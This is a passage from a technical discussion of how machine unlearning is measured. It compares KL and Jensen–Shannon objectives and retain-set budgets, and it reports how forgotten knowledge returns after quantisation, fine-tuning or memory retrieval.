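At a q of 0.001, these are 2.0 and 0.007. The KL version starts with a large change while the retain penalty still has no gradient, and in the experiment the quality of the model's general answers dropped early and never recovered. With the Jensen–Shannon version, the initial change is small and the two halves of the loss stay in balance. After this version was used on a set of little-known facts, a Llama model could not answer any forgotten question, even when it was paraphrased, and its general answers stayed closer to the original model's quality than with the other methods.

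The Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, which helps in training but makes it less useful as a measure of distance. In the historical-fiction example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model is 0.54 nats for perfect unlearning and 0.69 nats for the nonsense word. KL(edited‖base) separates them much more clearly, at 2.84 and 13.8 nats.

### Budgets for damage to retained data

A budget makes more sense on the retain set than over all prompts, because the retain set is where the model's behavior should not change. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) sets one explicitly. The method flattens the predictions on the forget set as far as it can while keeping the loss on retained answers below (1 + α) times the base model's loss. A multiplier on the retain loss rises when that loss is above the limit and falls when it is below, much like the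 controller that Ziegler and colleagues used for KL in RLHF.

This budget uses only the probability of the correct answer, so it is not quite a KL budget. If the answers were sampled from the base model, the average rise in loss would equal the response KL(base‖edited). For human-written answers, the loss can stay the same or even fall while the rest of the distribution changes.

*Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) comes closer to a matched-KL comparison, though for image generators. It plots each model's KL from the pretrained model against its KL from the unwanted concepts. At the same distance from those concepts, models trained with explicit constraints stayed closer to the pretrained model than models trained with fixed penalty weights. But distance from the unwanted concepts doesn't measure closeness to a retrained model, and an image of pure noise could score well on it. A separate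 measure of how well the images matched descriptions of the unwanted concepts gave a similar result.

### A fixed KL that measures something else

*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) compares methods at a fixed KL of 0.104. This KL is between the training data before and after deletion, not between the outputs of two models, so this is not a matched-KL comparison of interventions.

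Guo and Cao study certified unlearning, which comes with a proof that the unlearned model is hard to distinguish from a retrained one. Apart from a small allowance δ, no set of possible weights may be more than e^ε times as likely under one procedure as under the other. This resembles a cap on the maximum log-ratio, with the retrained model as the reference. Existing methods estimate the retrained weights and add enough random noise to cover the error. Guo and Cao examine what happens when deletion requests come mostly from a few image classes, which makes the estimate less accurate.

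Removing 73 per cent of the images in two of ten equal classes gives a KL of 0.104 between the class proportions before and after. Deleting images at random barely changes the proportions; even 10,000 random deletions gave a KL of only about 0.00002. Fixing the KL at 0.104 therefore means that every method is tested on an equally uneven deletion. This sets the difficulty of the task but doesn't limit how much each method changes the model.

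Guo and Cao compare how far each unlearned classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, falls below that of a retrained one. On small photographs, their method fell short by 3.15 points and an earlier method by 9.28. They acknowledge that part of this gap may come from the difference between the retrained models, which scored 76.79 for their method and 78.43 for the earlier one. The unlearned models' scores differed by 4.5 points.

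### What a low KL on the retain set misses

A retain set samples only some of what a model can do. When Maini and colleagues used a related method to make a Llama 2 model forget 10 invented authors, its answers about the retained invented authors got much worse, those about real authors less so, and those about general world facts hardly changed. Because the damage was greatest close to the forgotten material, a retain set of general knowledge would have missed most of it, and one of only invented authors would have overstated the damage elsewhere.

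A low retain-set KL also does not show that the model has forgotten anything, since the base model itself scores zero. Forgetting needs its own test, and simple tests can mislead. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that repeated the word "always" and got near-perfect scores for forgetting. Singh and colleagues asked each question in 15 paraphrased forms, some with unrelated examples in front, and counted a fact as forgotten only if every answer was wrong. Many models that had seemed to forget could still answer at least one version.

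Both KL and these tests also describe the model only in its current form. Companies often quantise models, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits to save memory. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report that models trained to forget a set of news articles kept about 13 per cent of the original model's knowledge of them on average. After rounding to 4 bits, the figure was about 54 per cent. These are their scores for a method that raises the forget loss, with and without a KL penalty on the retain set:

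| Training | Precision | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Full | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| KL penalty | 4-bit | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| No penalty | Full | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No penalty | 4-bit | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without the penalty, rounding the weights restored no knowledge, but the model had already lost everything. With the penalty, rounding restored both the knowledge meant to be forgotten and the knowledge meant to be kept, as if it had moved the model back towards the base model. The proposed explanation is that training ends in a narrow region of weights where forgetting holds, so a small shift is enough to leave that region. Simulating the rounding during training and updating only the layers most involved in forgetting reduced the forget score after 4-bit rounding from 50.9 to 33.0.

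Further training can have the same effect. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on unrelated topics and found that forgotten answers returned under every unlearning method except their own, which showed little recovery. Forgotten answers may also return when the software around a model changes. Lin and colleagues' Qwen model scored 16.8 on the forget set alone and 30.1 with access to a store of memory records. Part of that rise may come from better writing, since the score counts shared words and the retain score also rose, from 19.1 to 48.8. In each case, a KL measured before the change would describe a model that people no longer use.
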